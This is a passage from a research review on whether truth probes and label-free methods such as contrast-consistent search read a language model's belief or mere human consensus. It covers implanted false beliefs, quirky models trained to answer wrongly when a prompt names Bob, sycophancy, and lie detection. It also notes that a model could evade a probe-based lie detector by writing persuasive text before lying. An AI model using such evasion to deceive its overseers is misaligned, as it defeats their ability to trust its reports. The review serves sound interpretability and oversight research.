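Slocum and colleagues tried this with an otherwise unmodified Llama 3.3 70B. For each claim, they had another model write 20 system prompts (instructions that precede the conversation) that were as convincing as possible, and used the one that worked best. The truth probe again classified most of the false claims as true. But this model seemed to retain the truth, since it often dropped the claim when told to answer from common sense and first principles, or when another model argued with it. Models trained on documents mostly kept the claim.

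This is the only result so far in which a probe classified a claim as true despite independent evidence that the model had not fully accepted it. It seems to count against the view that probes read belief. A probe that reads whether the preceding text supports a statement would produce the same result.

*Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) reports a different result using another tool, which it calls a Jacobian lens. The lens multiplies an intermediate activation by a fixed matrix to approximate that activation's effect on the model's final layer, then converts the result into words. When the prompt to the original Qwen3-8B contained a false claim, words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" were much more prominent in the lens's output than when the prompt contained no claim, although nothing in the prompt called the claim false.

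The linear probe classified prompted falsehoods as true, while the lens found signs that the model represented them as false. The comparison is loose because one experiment used a 70-billion-parameter model and long persuasive prompts, while the other used a much smaller model and a single sentence. The two results may also be compatible. A model can represent both that a claim fits the preceding text and that the claim is wrong, and each instrument may detect one of these. Running both instruments on the same model and prompts would settle whether they do.

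Sutradhar and Roger were mainly trying to produce a model that would believe whatever its prompt stated. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false claims, each document preceded by its claim in a marked part of the prompt. They then supplied claims that the model had never seen, and counted a response only if it acted on the claim without citing the prompt as the source. On simple questions the rate rose with the number of claims in training:

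| Claims in training | Responses that acted on an unseen claim |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 9% |
| 100 | 65% |
| 10,000 | 86% |

In the trained model, the lens no longer showed words related to falsehood when a false claim appeared in the marked part of the prompt, so the claim looked like a true one. Yet this model abandoned its claims under repeated questioning more often than models trained on documents about a single claim. The absence of these words therefore doesn't guarantee a firm belief, and neither does a high probe score.

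### Belief or assertion?

Two hypotheses could explain most of these results. The first is that the truth probe measures what the model believes, and that enough documents change the belief. The second is that it measures whether the text the model has seen, in training or in the prompt, asserts the statement.

| Situation | If the probe reads belief | If it reads assertion | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
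| Documents implant a claim and the model acts on it | true | true | mostly true |
| The model plays a character, with little text about the claim | false | false | a rise of 0.05 |
| A prompt argues for a claim, and the model drops it when challenged | false | true | mostly true |
| Insecure code makes a model defend atrocities | higher | no change | higher |

The documents can't show which account is right, because forty thousand documents that confidently assert a claim also give a reader good reason to believe it. A person who had read only those documents about baking would also believe that 450°F is the right temperature.

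The prompt favours the assertion account, but a defender of the belief account can reply that beliefs can change with the evidence at hand. A model may believe a conclusion while a convincing argument for it is the best evidence available, then stop believing it when someone objects. Slocum and colleagues found that apparent web search results strongly move an ordinary model towards or away from a falsehood. They also found that a warning about false training lowered the probe's scores more for prompted claims than for implanted ones, as we would expect if the prompted claims were lightly held beliefs. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) reaches a compatible conclusion with a different method, describing truth directions as sensitive to context.

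Whichever account is right, the sensitivity is a problem for lie detection. If a page of confident argument is enough to make the probe classify a falsehood as true, a model could evade detection by writing such a page before it lies.

Slocum and colleagues ran a control that suggests a cleaner test. They told an ordinary model to pretend to believe a false claim, and it did so convincingly on most questions. But in scenarios where a false answer would cause real harm, the pretending model repeated its subtle falsehoods and its false reports of earlier events much less often than a model with the same claims implanted. This gives researchers a model that asserts something it demonstrably doesn't believe. If a truth probe scored the pretended claims as true, it would be detecting what the model asserts rather than what it believes. Models fine-tuned to give wrong answers on a cue, or to repeat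 politically motivated falsehoods, could serve the same purpose.

None of these would show whether a probe tracks truth or accepted belief, since the public also knows that the claims are false. A test that distinguishes the two needs cases where the model is right and most people are wrong.

### An invented public that is wrong

Synthetic documents could make accepted belief differ from truth if some recorded facts and others recorded opinions. Suppose they describe an invented island with a reservoir fed by either a river or an underground spring. Logs show how the water level changes over the year. A sharp drop every dry season would suggest a river, and a constant level would suggest a spring. Newspapers, school lessons and letters show what the islanders believe about the source.

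The matched corpora of Kumar and colleagues suit this well. Researchers would write four versions, crossing what the logs imply with what the islanders accept, train a model on each, and score "A river feeds the reservoir" with a probe fitted beforehand on cities and vocabulary. The average score can then be written as

score = a + b·T + c·A

where T is 1 if the logs point to a river and A is 1 if the islanders accept that it is a river. Both are 0 otherwise. The scores from the simplified picture in which acceptance has twice the length of truth would look like this:

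| | Islanders say river (A = 1) | Islanders say spring (A = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Logs imply a river (T = 1) | 5 | 1 |
| Logs imply a spring (T = 0) | 4 | 0 |

Changing the logs raises the score by 1 in either column, so b = 1. Changing the islanders' opinion raises it by 4 in either row, so c = 4. For a probe that tracked only truth, c would be near zero. For real probes, both b and c would probably be above zero, and the experiment would measure the size of each rather than classify the probe as tracking either truth or opinion.

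No document could state outright what the logs imply, because a probe that reads assertion would respond to that statement and b would no longer measure truth. The model would have to draw the inference itself, and a separate question could check whether it had, such as how far the level will fall in a three-month drought. If the model predicts no fall although the logs record one every year, it has accepted the islanders' claim, and its probe score doesn't show what the probe would read in a model that had made the inference.

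### Misconceptions that people hold now

Real misconceptions are less artificial test cases than an invented island. Many people think that summer comes when the earth is nearest the sun, but the earth is nearest in early January, during the northern winter. One could look for evidence that a model knows this without mentioning the popular belief, either by giving it the earth's distances from the sun in January and July and asking how much stronger sunlight is in January, or by asking why Australia has summer then.

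*TruthfulQA* (2021), a benchmark of 817 questions in 38 categories, is a natural source of material because false answers to its questions often imitate popular misconceptions. The best model in the original tests, a version of GPT-3, was truthful on only 58% of the questions. Larger models did worse than smaller ones, as one might expect if they had learned more thoroughly what people say. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) used another collection, CommonClaim, for a probe trained without labels, and describes many of that collection's questions as designed to exploit common misconceptions. One of the paper's prompts introduces a professor who researches each claim without "falling prey to any common myths".

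A collection of misconceptions needs sorting before it can test whether a probe tracks accepted belief. People answered 94% of the questions in *TruthfulQA* truthfully, so most people probably do not hold most of the misconceptions in it. Researchers would need a survey to identify the ones a majority holds. They would then report the probe's results on these alone, because an average over the whole collection would mostly reflect questions on which truth and majority opinion agree.

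A probe that scored perfectly on a list of common misconceptions could still be tracking expert opinion instead of truth, because whoever writes the answer key relies on experts or reference works that have it right. A probe that tracked what astronomers accept would be as firm as one that tracked the truth in rejecting the popular belief that summer comes when Earth is closest to the sun. Current misconceptions can therefore rule out that a probe follows the general public, which would be worth knowing, but not that it follows the experts. Experts' mistakes are the ones that matter on questions where a very capable AI might know more than anyone.

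### Models that stop at a date

To test whether a probe tracks truth or expert opinion, researchers need a case in which the experts were wrong and later found out. Researchers now know the right answer in such a case, but so do today's models. A modern model playing Darwin, for example, has still read about DNA. Training a model only on text from before 1882 keeps that later knowledge out.

Researchers would train several models on text up to different dates and give each its own truth probe, trained on simple facts as reference works of the time recorded them. To establish what each model knows about ulcers, they would again ask it to predict the results of an antibiotic trial. The outcomes might look like this, with "A bacterium causes most peptic ulcers" as the test statement:

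| Text ends in | Most doctors accept the statement | Model predicts that antibiotics prevent relapse | Truth-tracking probe | Acceptance-tracking probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | no | no | false | false |
| 1988 | no | yes | true | false |
| 2005 | yes | yes | true | true |

Only the 1988 model can be used to distinguish the probes. In its case, the truth differs from what most doctors accept, the model's predictions show that it has worked out the truth, and the probe was trained only on settled facts. The table is based on the assumption that the 1975 model shares the doctors' mistake, so a good probe should report that mistaken belief. The 2005 model is a control to check whether a probe trained this way works on statements about ulcers at all.

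The design has practical difficulties. Later knowledge leaks into old text through modern introductions, footnotes and wrongly dated scans, and a single leaked page about *Helicobacter* could spoil the ulcer test. There is also much less text from before 1900 than from before 2000, so a model trained only on the older text may be too weak to detect errors in its sources. Every case would then look like the 1975 row. Later cutoff dates allow stronger models but leave fewer overturned beliefs to test.

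Acceptance also changes gradually. By 1988 some specialists were already arguing for the bacterium, so a probe that marked the statement as true might be tracking this minority's opinion rather than the evidence. A fair test would include false minority claims that had received similar attention, such as Rosenow's streptococci. A probe that marked any claim with a few determined advocates as true would do so for both bacteria, and one that tracked the opinion of most doctors would mark both claims as false.

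## Can methods without human labels separate truth from consensus?

If human labels push a probe towards what people accept, an obvious remedy is to train it without them. The best-known attempt is contrast-consistent search (CCS). *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed it as a way to find what a model knows when nobody can rely on its output or on human judgment. CCS relies on the fact that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true. It searches the model's activations for a direction that fits this pattern, without using labels for which statements are true.

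### How contrast-consistent search works

The method turns each yes-no question into a contrast pair, two texts that differ only in the answer. For "Are cats mammals?", x⁺ is "Are cats mammals? Yes" and x⁻ is "Are cats mammals? No". The activations for the two texts differ both because only one answer is true and because the final words differ. Burns and colleagues remove the effect of the final word by subtracting the average activation of the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text's activation, and doing the same for the "No" texts.

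A linear probe then gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻. Training minimises the average of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by giving every text 0.5. The second term, the confidence loss, therefore penalises the probe unless at least one probability is close to zero. If a probe gives 0.9 and 0.3, the consistency loss is (0.9 + 0.3 − 1)² = 0.04, the confidence loss is 0.3² = 0.09, and the total is 0.13.

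The probe's answer to the question is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. Swapping "true" and "false" throughout doesn't change a consistent probe's loss, so the method sorts answers into two groups without indicating which is true. Burns and colleagues tried both options and reported the more accurate one, so they used the test labels for this one choice, and the reported accuracy can't fall below 50%.

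They tested six models on ten sets of questions, including the sentiment of film reviews, the topic of a text and common-sense reasoning. They left one model out of the averages because its training had included most of these sets. For the other five, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. They also tried to mislead the models by starting each prompt with wrongly answered questions. This had a large effect only on UnifiedQA, where the accuracy of the model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

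This result may not show that the probe keeps tracking the truth when the model gives false answers, because correctly answered questions at the start of the prompt had a similar effect. The model may simply have performed worse because the prompt was unusual. Burns and colleagues also didn't test the method on deliberate lies. People can answer all of these questions, so a probe that tracked what people accept as true would score about the same.

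### What the method found instead of truth

Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the method on LLaMA 30b with plain sentences and their negations. The probes had very low losses (0.003–0.013), but their accuracy was only 50–57%. At one layer, the probe's output averaged 0.990 for sentences without a negation and 0.012 for sentences with one. It had learned to detect the word "not", which brings both losses close to zero. Subtracting each group's average activation should make this hard for a linear probe, because any weighted sum of the activations then has the same average in both groups. The probe behind these figures had a hidden layer of 100 neurons and could use other differences between the groups, although the other set-ups Levinstein and Herrmann tried had similar results.

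In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that the problem is general. For any yes-no property h of a question, however irrelevant, with a value of 1 or 0, a probe can give x⁺ the score h and x⁻ the score 1 − h. The scores add up to 1 and one of them is 0, so the loss is exactly zero and can't favour truth over h. The proof doesn't show that a model's activations contain such a signal, or that training would find it, so they also ran experiments.

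In one experiment, they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each film review's prompt and ran the prompts through Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The label-free methods' accuracy at identifying positive reviews fell to chance. Many of the CCS probes instead sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word. Both texts in a pair contain the same added word, so a probe that relied only on that word would give both the same score and have a high loss. These probes must have relied on a combination, such as whether "positive" appears with "Banana" or "negative" with "Shed". The model evidently represents even this pointless combination strongly enough for a linear probe to find it.

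Another experiment comes closer to testing consensus. The prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews and said that everyone agrees with her and copies her answers. The researchers chose her opinion of each review at random and included it in the prompt. The label-free methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but did badly at predicting the review's own sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes might not represent her opinion, since they could be detecting whether the final word matches the one attributed to her.

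A further test rules out word matching, because the prompt didn't give Alice's answer for the text in question. Instead, worked examples showed her classifying texts by topic, correctly except when the text was about a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted her wrong answer for companies while doing well on other topics. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting weights. Two simpler methods, which look for the largest difference or for clusters, mostly gave the correct topic. Methods without human labels can therefore pick up a character's opinion instead of the truth, but they don't always do so.

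After this work, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues were more than 95% confident that CCS was unlikely to be directly helpful for aligning AI, and 70% confident that the same was true of consistency-based methods in general.

Newer models have the same weakness. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B which of two solutions to a maths problem was correct. When the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The researchers also asked whether each of a collection of political claims was factually correct, but the labels from nearly every method matched the claims' political leaning better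 than their accuracy.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* groups the contrast pairs by their activations and subtracts the averages within each group, which should remove a distraction such as the word "Banana". This is unlikely to help if the distraction is whether people accept an answer. On settled questions, the accepted answers are almost exactly the true ones, so subtracting the signal for acceptance would also remove the signal for truth.

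### Testing the coherence argument with numbers

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that logical coherence can't isolate truth even in principle. Let P be any property of a statement x, such as being commonly believed. Then

Pr(x and P(x)) + Pr(not x or not P(x)) = 1

This holds because the two events are opposites, so "true and commonly believed" obeys the laws of probability just as "true" does. They conclude that coherence checks will rule out some properties but leave many besides truth.

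The equation is correct, but it compares a property with its opposite, whereas CCS compares the scores of a statement and its negation. If nobody has considered whether x is true, neither x nor its negation is "true and commonly believed". A probe for this property would give both a score of 0, for a loss of (0 − 1)² + 0² = 1.

Coherence can therefore do more than the argument suggests. For example, suppose people are evenly divided about x, and a model has inferred that x is very probably true.

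| What the probe reads | Score for x | Score for not-x | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's belief | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| Average human credence | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| "Most people believe it" | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The model's own credence (its degree of belief, between 0 and 1) has by far the lowest loss, so on open questions coherence correctly favors it.

Checking for coherence doesn't catch an error that everyone shares. Suppose x is true but people are confident that it is false, as doctors once were about bacteria causing ulcers. Average human credence is 0.05 for x and 0.95 for its negation, so its loss is also 0.0025. "Most people believe it" scores 0 for x and 1 for the negation, so its loss is zero, which is lower than the loss for the model's belief.

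The same calculation works for the four rules that a probe could follow while passing an ordinary test, if each one outputs exactly 0 or 1:

| What the probe reads | Loss where people are right | Loss where people are wrong | Loss where people have no view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Acceptance | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "True and accepted" | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "True or accepted" | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Both mixed rules contradict themselves where people are wrong, because they mark a statement and its negation both false or both true. Researchers could detect this contradiction without knowing who is right. If Bao and colleagues are correct that their probes capture an overlap between truth and common belief, running those probes on pairs of opposite claims should reveal the contradiction. A probe that tracks only what people accept would pass this check wherever people have a view.

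The choice of training questions matters because the loss is an average. Suppose human credence is 0.95 for the accepted answer on 950 of 1,000 questions and 0.5 on the other 50, which are open questions. The average loss is then about 0.015 for human credence and 0.0025 for a model that is 95% sure of every answer. This gap of 0.012 is small. One of Levinstein and Herrmann's probes had a loss of about that size, 0.013, although its answers were no better than guesses. On the 50 open questions alone, the gap would be about 0.25. Researchers could train the method only on open questions, since it needs no labels.

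### What changes if the probe can rescale the signal

These figures assume that the probe outputs each signal unchanged. A real probe can multiply a signal by a large weight or add a constant to it. Suppose people's average credence in x is 0.52. If the probe subtracts 0.5, multiplies by 150 and applies the sigmoid, the score for x becomes sigmoid(3), or about 0.95, and the score for its negation becomes about 0.05. The loss falls from about 0.23 to about 0.002, and a weak human leaning looks as certain as the model's belief.

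The signal for "most people believe it" is harder to fix by rescaling. It has the same value for x and its negation, so any rescaled version still gives both the same score p. The loss is then (2p − 1)² + p². Rescaling can reduce this from 1 to 0.2, at p = 0.4, but no further. Credences of exactly 0.5 have the same problem. But people almost always lean one way or the other, so the model's belief would have an advantage only if the probe's weights were limited.

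A probe could also read different things from the two texts. It could score the "Yes" text by whether most people believe the answer is yes, and the "No" text by whether it is false that most people believe this. On a question where people have no view, the scores are 0 and 1, so the loss is zero. Levinstein and Herrmann's equation describes this case. Such a probe requires activations that combine public opinion with the final word, and the "Banana" experiment suggests that models can represent such combinations.

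Stricter logical checks would rule out some versions of consensus but not others. Suppose one person believes both A and B, a second believes only A, and a third believes only B. Most of them believe A and most believe B, but only one in three believes "A and B". So "most people believe it" fails a test that requires "A and B" to hold whenever A and B each hold. But if each person's credences obey the laws of probability, the average of their credences does too, so it passes any test based on those laws. For example, if each person's credences in x and not-x add up to 1, so do the averages. Real people are less coherent than this, but a model's picture of what a sensible person would think may be coherent.

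### Does a model have only a few truth-like features?

If several signals are coherent, researchers still have to choose between them. Collin Burns, who led the original work on CCS, argued in 2022 that this should take little extra information. For a typical question, it may help a model to represent whether an answer is true and whether a person would call it true. It would rarely help to represent whether Bill Gates would call it true, unless the prompt asked about him. Researchers could therefore list every direction that behaves like truth and pick the right one. Burns expected this choice to take one to three bits of information, equivalent to the answers to one to three yes-no questions, which is enough to pick from up to eight candidates.

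He also proposed a way to get that bit without labels. On a question too hard for people, a prediction of human opinion should be close to 0.5, while the belief of a model that knows the answer should be close to 0 or 1. The numerical test uses an open question in the same way, but here researchers could also take the direction that tracks the model's belief on open questions and apply it to settled ones. Coherence can't distinguish the two theories of ulcers, but a direction chosen on other questions might, if the model represents its beliefs about both kinds of question in the same way.

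Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list of candidates would be short. They argue that a model can predict internet text better if it represents superstitions and the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people. Burns could reply that ten bits of information are enough to pick one candidate out of 1,000. Getting those bits is the harder problem, because many of the rival signals would also give confident answers to questions that divide the public.

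For example, the average human credence that a $15 minimum wage would raise unemployment might be 0.5, but supporters may be 95% sure that it wouldn't and opponents 95% sure that it would. A model's own credence, based on the evidence, might be only 70% in one answer. That belief has a loss of 0.3² = 0.09, compared with 0.0025 for either camp's, so a rule that picks the most confident signal would choose one camp's belief over the model's.

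Existing methods also give extreme scores to statements that may be neither true nor false. Canavan and colleagues tested the methods on Llama 3.1 70B with a mix of solutions to maths problems and statements of political values. Ideally, the scores would be extreme for the maths and close to the middle for the values. Some methods ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones with an AUROC above 0.8. But for every method that used no labels from the task itself, the maths accounted for less than 60% of the variation in scores, where 50% would mean that the scores varied just as much for the values. An extreme score is therefore weak evidence that the model contains knowledge that people lack.

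Finding all the candidates may also be difficult. Burns suggested searching for them one at a time and requiring each new one to be uncorrelated with those already found. But a model's beliefs and its predictions of human opinion should be highly correlated. If they agree on 850 of 900 questions and half the answers are "yes", the correlation is about 0.89. A search that found the predictions of human opinion first would then reject the model's beliefs. Running the search only on open questions would avoid this, since human opinion varies little there.

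The model may not represent its own belief at all. Burns guessed that the models of 2022 represented roughly what a human would say is true and nothing more. If so, experiments on those models could not have shown whether the method can separate a model's belief from what a human would say, because only the latter was present. He expected more capable models to represent both.

### Coherence across many answers

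Later methods check more than whether a statement fits with its negation. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes internal coherence maximisation, which searches for a logically consistent set of labels in which the model can predict each label from the others. For instance, a model that has labelled several solutions to similar problems should be able to predict the next label easily.

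One of the paper's tests shows what this approach can achieve when people are poor judges. On a task where pretrained models far outperform people, five annotators got 53.8% of the training examples and 60% of the test examples right. Their labels were perfectly consistent despite these errors, so consistency doesn't guarantee truth. Prompting a model with these labels failed to bring out its full ability. But accuracy this close to chance suggests that the annotators mostly couldn't tell the answer, rather than sharing a confident mistake. The task therefore resembles an open question, where coherence has the best chance of helping.

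The paper also includes a task designed to be impossible, in which the better of two poems is always the one that mentions the sun. Internal coherence maximisation fails on it because a model has no reason to connect a poem's quality with the sun. The method can elicit only a concept that already stands out to the model, so if acceptance stands out more than truth, it will elicit acceptance.

Methods without human labels may still recover the consensus rather than the truth on questions where people share a mistake. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) analyses internal coherence maximisation together with related methods, such as debate between models. It defines coherence as the joint likelihood of a model's behaviours under the pretrained model. The paper therefore calls the whole process semi-supervised, although the later stage uses no labels. The pretrained model learned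 its probabilities largely from what people wrote. For a model trained on medicine up to 1980, "stress causes ulcers" and "reducing acid is the best treatment" fit together well. The bacterial theory and "antibiotics cure ulcers" also fit together, but far less of the text supports them. The most coherent set of labels would be the view doctors held at the time, unless the model had worked out the truth for itself.

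### Can agreement among models replace human labels?

Another way to avoid human labels is to ask several models and trust the answer most of them give. If the models make different mistakes, a vote should cancel many of them out. Five independent models that are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority 68% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote is no more accurate than one model.

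Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested whether combining many model answers is more accurate than taking one. Five open models of 4 to 235 billion parameters each answered every yes-no question 25 times, for 125 votes per question. The questions covered reading passages, common sense, specialist knowledge and events after the models' training. None of the five methods they tried for combining votes consistently beat a single answer, and all five did no better than chance on events after training.

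The result for future events is little evidence about truth and consensus, since no voting rule can extract knowledge that no model has. The 35 specialist questions, from a test called Humanity's Last Exam, are more relevant. The paper reports an accuracy of 5.7% on them, or two correct answers, while single answers from the individual models were right 10–28% of the time. However, the exam's compilers kept only questions that leading models had failed, so a low score was likely. Voting also makes a low score worse even when the models' errors are unrelated. Five independent models that are each right 20% of the time produce a correct majority only 6% of the time.

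Maths problems give better evidence that the models share mistakes, because a wrong answer can be any number. In one collection, when more than one model got a problem wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. Asking one model repeatedly didn't add much variety either. Making its answers more random changed the most common answer in only 2.9% of cases.

To test whether shared knowledge explains the agreement, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues gave the models 10,000 random strings of 32 characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D after each one. No answer was correct, but some pairs of models still agreed more often than chance, with a correlation (Cohen's kappa) of up to 0.35. If both models chose each letter equally often, this would mean agreeing on about 51% of the strings instead of 25%. Cohen's kappa allows for a general preference for one letter, so these models must have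 responded to the strings themselves in similar ways.

The control shows that models can agree without sharing any knowledge or misconception. It doesn't show how much of their agreement on real questions arises this way, because a model may rely on some habits only when it has no basis for an answer. Replacing human labels with agreement between models is a problem because that agreement could reflect a mistake they all learned from the same text, or a habit unrelated to the question.

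One of the five voting rules, "surprisingly popular," is designed to find the truth when most voters are wrong. Each voter gives an answer and predicts how others will vote, and the rule picks the answer that gets more votes than predicted. Suppose 80% of people think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and expect 95% to agree. The other 20% know it is Harrisburg but expect 80% to say Philadelphia. The average prediction for Philadelphia is 92%, but only 80% vote for it, so the rule picks the correct answer, "not Philadelphia."

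The rule works only if a minority knows the truth and also knows what the majority thinks. On the specialist questions, it was right about 20% of the time, since choosing the opposite of its answer was right 80% of the time. That is better than the 5.7% reported for these questions but much worse than tossing a coin. The models predicted each other's votes well but were poor at identifying the correct answers. If informed minorities are rare among models, the comparison between votes and predictions mostly reflects differences other than knowledge of the truth.

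This study compared the models' answers, not their internal representations. Five models could all give the accepted answer while some of them represented it as false, and probes might then reveal a disagreement that doesn't appear in the votes. Canavan and colleagues tried voting inside a single model by combining up to 256 directions in its activations. On the political claims, the only method that matched factual accuracy better than political leaning was combining the directions along which activations varied most. But combining directions didn't work reliably in their other tests.

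Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest using predicted agreement as a warning that a question needs checking, and expect votes to become more informative if models learn from separate data. On the cause of ulcers, for example, one model might learn from textbooks and another only from patients' records and drug trial results. If both gave bacteria as the cause, their agreement would be much better evidence than agreement between two models trained on the same textbooks.

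## Does a probe trained on questions people can answer work on questions they cannot?

If methods without labels can also track human consensus, researchers may prefer to keep human labels and use them only where people are almost certainly right. They would then depend on the probe also working on questions that nobody can answer. The vault owner in the ELK story takes the same approach by training the reporter on thefts that anyone would notice.

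A probe trained on questions people can answer works on questions they cannot if the model represents truth in the same way for all true statements, whatever their subject and difficulty. A direction learned from statements about cities and simple sums would then also work for statements about the cause of a disease. The probe fails if the model represents hard truths differently from easy ones, or doesn't represent them at all. It also fails if the easy truths share a second property, such as being widely accepted, and the probe detects that property instead.

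### Models that answer differently for Alice and Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested this assumption on models they had trained to give wrong answers to some prompts. They fine-tuned eight models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 sets of two-option questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each was trained to answer correctly if the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule if it contained Bob.

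| Question | When Bob's answer is "yes" |
|---|---|
| Is this city the capital of its region? | It is the region's most populous city. |
| Is this city in the northern hemisphere? | Its longitude is above zero. |
| Is this review positive? | It contains a word from a list of 2,000 positive words. |
| Is this sum correct? | The result is the true sum with its first digit raised by one. |

To Bob, 37 + 15 = 62 is true and 37 + 15 = 52 is false.

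They also ranked the questions by difficulty. A sum counted as harder if the smaller of its two numbers was larger, and a question about a city counted as harder if fewer people lived there. In the main test, they trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied them to the hardest quarter of Bob's, where the model's answers follow the wrong rule.

In Alice's prompts, the right answer and the answer the model is about to give are the same, so a probe could learn either. Bob's prompts separate them. Probes on the middle layers mostly kept tracking the right answer, while some on later layers tracked the model's output instead. Performance on Alice's questions doesn't show which layers will do this, so Mallen and colleagues chose a layer by a rule fixed in advance, taking the earliest one whose AUROC was at least 95% as far above chance as the best layer's. If the best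 layer scores 0.90, for example, the rule picks the first layer that reaches 0.88.

They measured success against a floor and a ceiling. The floor, an AUROC of 0.53, came from a probe trained on Bob's answers, and the ceiling, 0.87, from one trained on the right answers in Alice's prompts. The best method, a logistic regression that reads the activations for both possible answers, reached 0.79. The share of the gap that it recovered was

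(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) ≈ 0.76

or 75% before rounding. When the probe had to cope only with the change from Alice to Bob, without the jump in difficulty, it recovered 89%. The results varied by subject, from 92% for hemispheres and reviews to 40% for school science questions.

CCS, the label-free method, recovered 54% when Mallen and colleagues trained it on Alice's easy questions. Its share fell to 15% when they trained it on all the questions, including Bob's hard ones, which is how its inventors meant people to use it. This suggests that training such methods on open questions may work poorly, although the larger training set also mixed the two names, which may have interfered with the method.

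### What the quirky models leave open

The probes often matched the right answer when the model's output was wrong, which is encouraging for lie detection. But some of this success is easy to achieve even without training a probe. Mallen and colleagues also tried random directions, using Alice's easy questions only to decide which end meant "true", and a slight majority of those directions also matched the right answer in Bob's prompts.

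It is also doubtful that these models lie. In four of the 12 sets, the prompt asks what the character thinks, as in "Does Bob think that ...?" A model that has learned Bob's habits and answers "yes" is then correctly reporting Bob's opinion.

A bigger problem with using the experiment to study consensus is that, if Bob stands for the public, the training labels marked the public's errors as false. Alice's easy sums included results like 37 + 15 = 62 with the label "false", so a probe that followed Bob's rule would have done badly in training. Real truth probes are trained without such examples, because their training data leave out the questions on which people are mistaken.

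Mallen and colleagues' reverse test suggests what could happen without it. They trained probes on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts and applied them to Alice's. These probes did not follow the model's output either, and their results still matched Bob's answers on questions where the two characters disagree. The models apparently represented both the truth and Bob's rule whichever name was in the prompt, and the training labels determined which one the probe detected.

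A small change would make this a test of the consensus problem. Researchers could delete every training question on which Alice and Bob disagree, so that the remaining labels match both of their answers, and then test the probe on the deleted questions. This wouldn't work for the sums, because Bob rejects every correct one, but it could work for cities and reviews.

For reviews, science questions and one set of logic questions, Mallen and colleagues defined "hard" by how badly a family of language models predicted the answers. But the case that matters for oversight is one where people are unsure of an answer that the model can get right. The designers also knew every answer, and the right answer was the one that people accept.

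Mallen and colleagues point out that a probe needn't be more reliable than other sources of information to be useful, as long as its errors are unrelated to theirs. If a probe had learned what people accept as true, its errors would be related to reviewers' errors on exactly the questions where reviewers need help.

### Does a strong model copy its supervisor's mistakes?

In 2023, researchers at OpenAI studied a similar bet, on fine-tuning whole models instead of probes, under the name weak-to-strong generalization. A weak model labels the training data, and a stronger one learns from those labels. The weak model stands in for people who supervise an AI more capable than themselves, and the question is whether the student copies the teacher's errors or does better than the teacher. (The share of the gap recovered, which Mallen and colleagues report, is an adaptation of the measure from this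 work.)

The student copied only some of the teacher's errors. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result as showing that strong students can correct a weak teacher without access to the right answers. The OpenAI team also gave some students extra training on unlabelled text related to the task before training them on the teacher's labels. This reliably brought their answers closer to the right ones. A likely reason is that a student that already has a clear concept of what the task is about can fit that concept more easily than the teacher's scattered misunderstandings.

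The student can, however, learn errors that follow a simple pattern. Harris and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with the user. If raters tend to reward agreement, "agree with the user" is a simple rule that explains many of the ratings, so the student learns it. This fits Krestnikov's finding that small models favoured correct solutions over random errors but had no such preference when the errors all followed one false rule.

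Fine-tuning taught Mallen and colleagues' models Bob's rule for sums but had little effect on capital cities, where the floor was 0.89 and the ceiling 0.93. When the researchers adjusted all of a model's weights instead of a small added set, the best probe's share of the gap between floor and ceiling fell from 76% to 69%.

Few errors are as systematic as a mistaken consensus. A student model can also copy a mistaken consensus more easily than a weak model's mistakes, because its training data contains a vast amount of text by people who hold the mistaken view and very little by weak models. Experiments that use weak models as teachers may therefore understate how large the problem would be with human teachers.

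### Truth that the model has to work out

The tests so far have trained probes on easy questions and tested them on harder ones of the same kind. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) kept the facts simple but varied how many steps it takes to establish whether a statement is true.

| Task | Example of a true statement |
|---|---|
| Recall one fact | The city of Paris is in France. |
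| Recall two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. |
| Count over five cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. |
| One arithmetic operation | 37 + 15 = 52 |
| Three arithmetic operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 |

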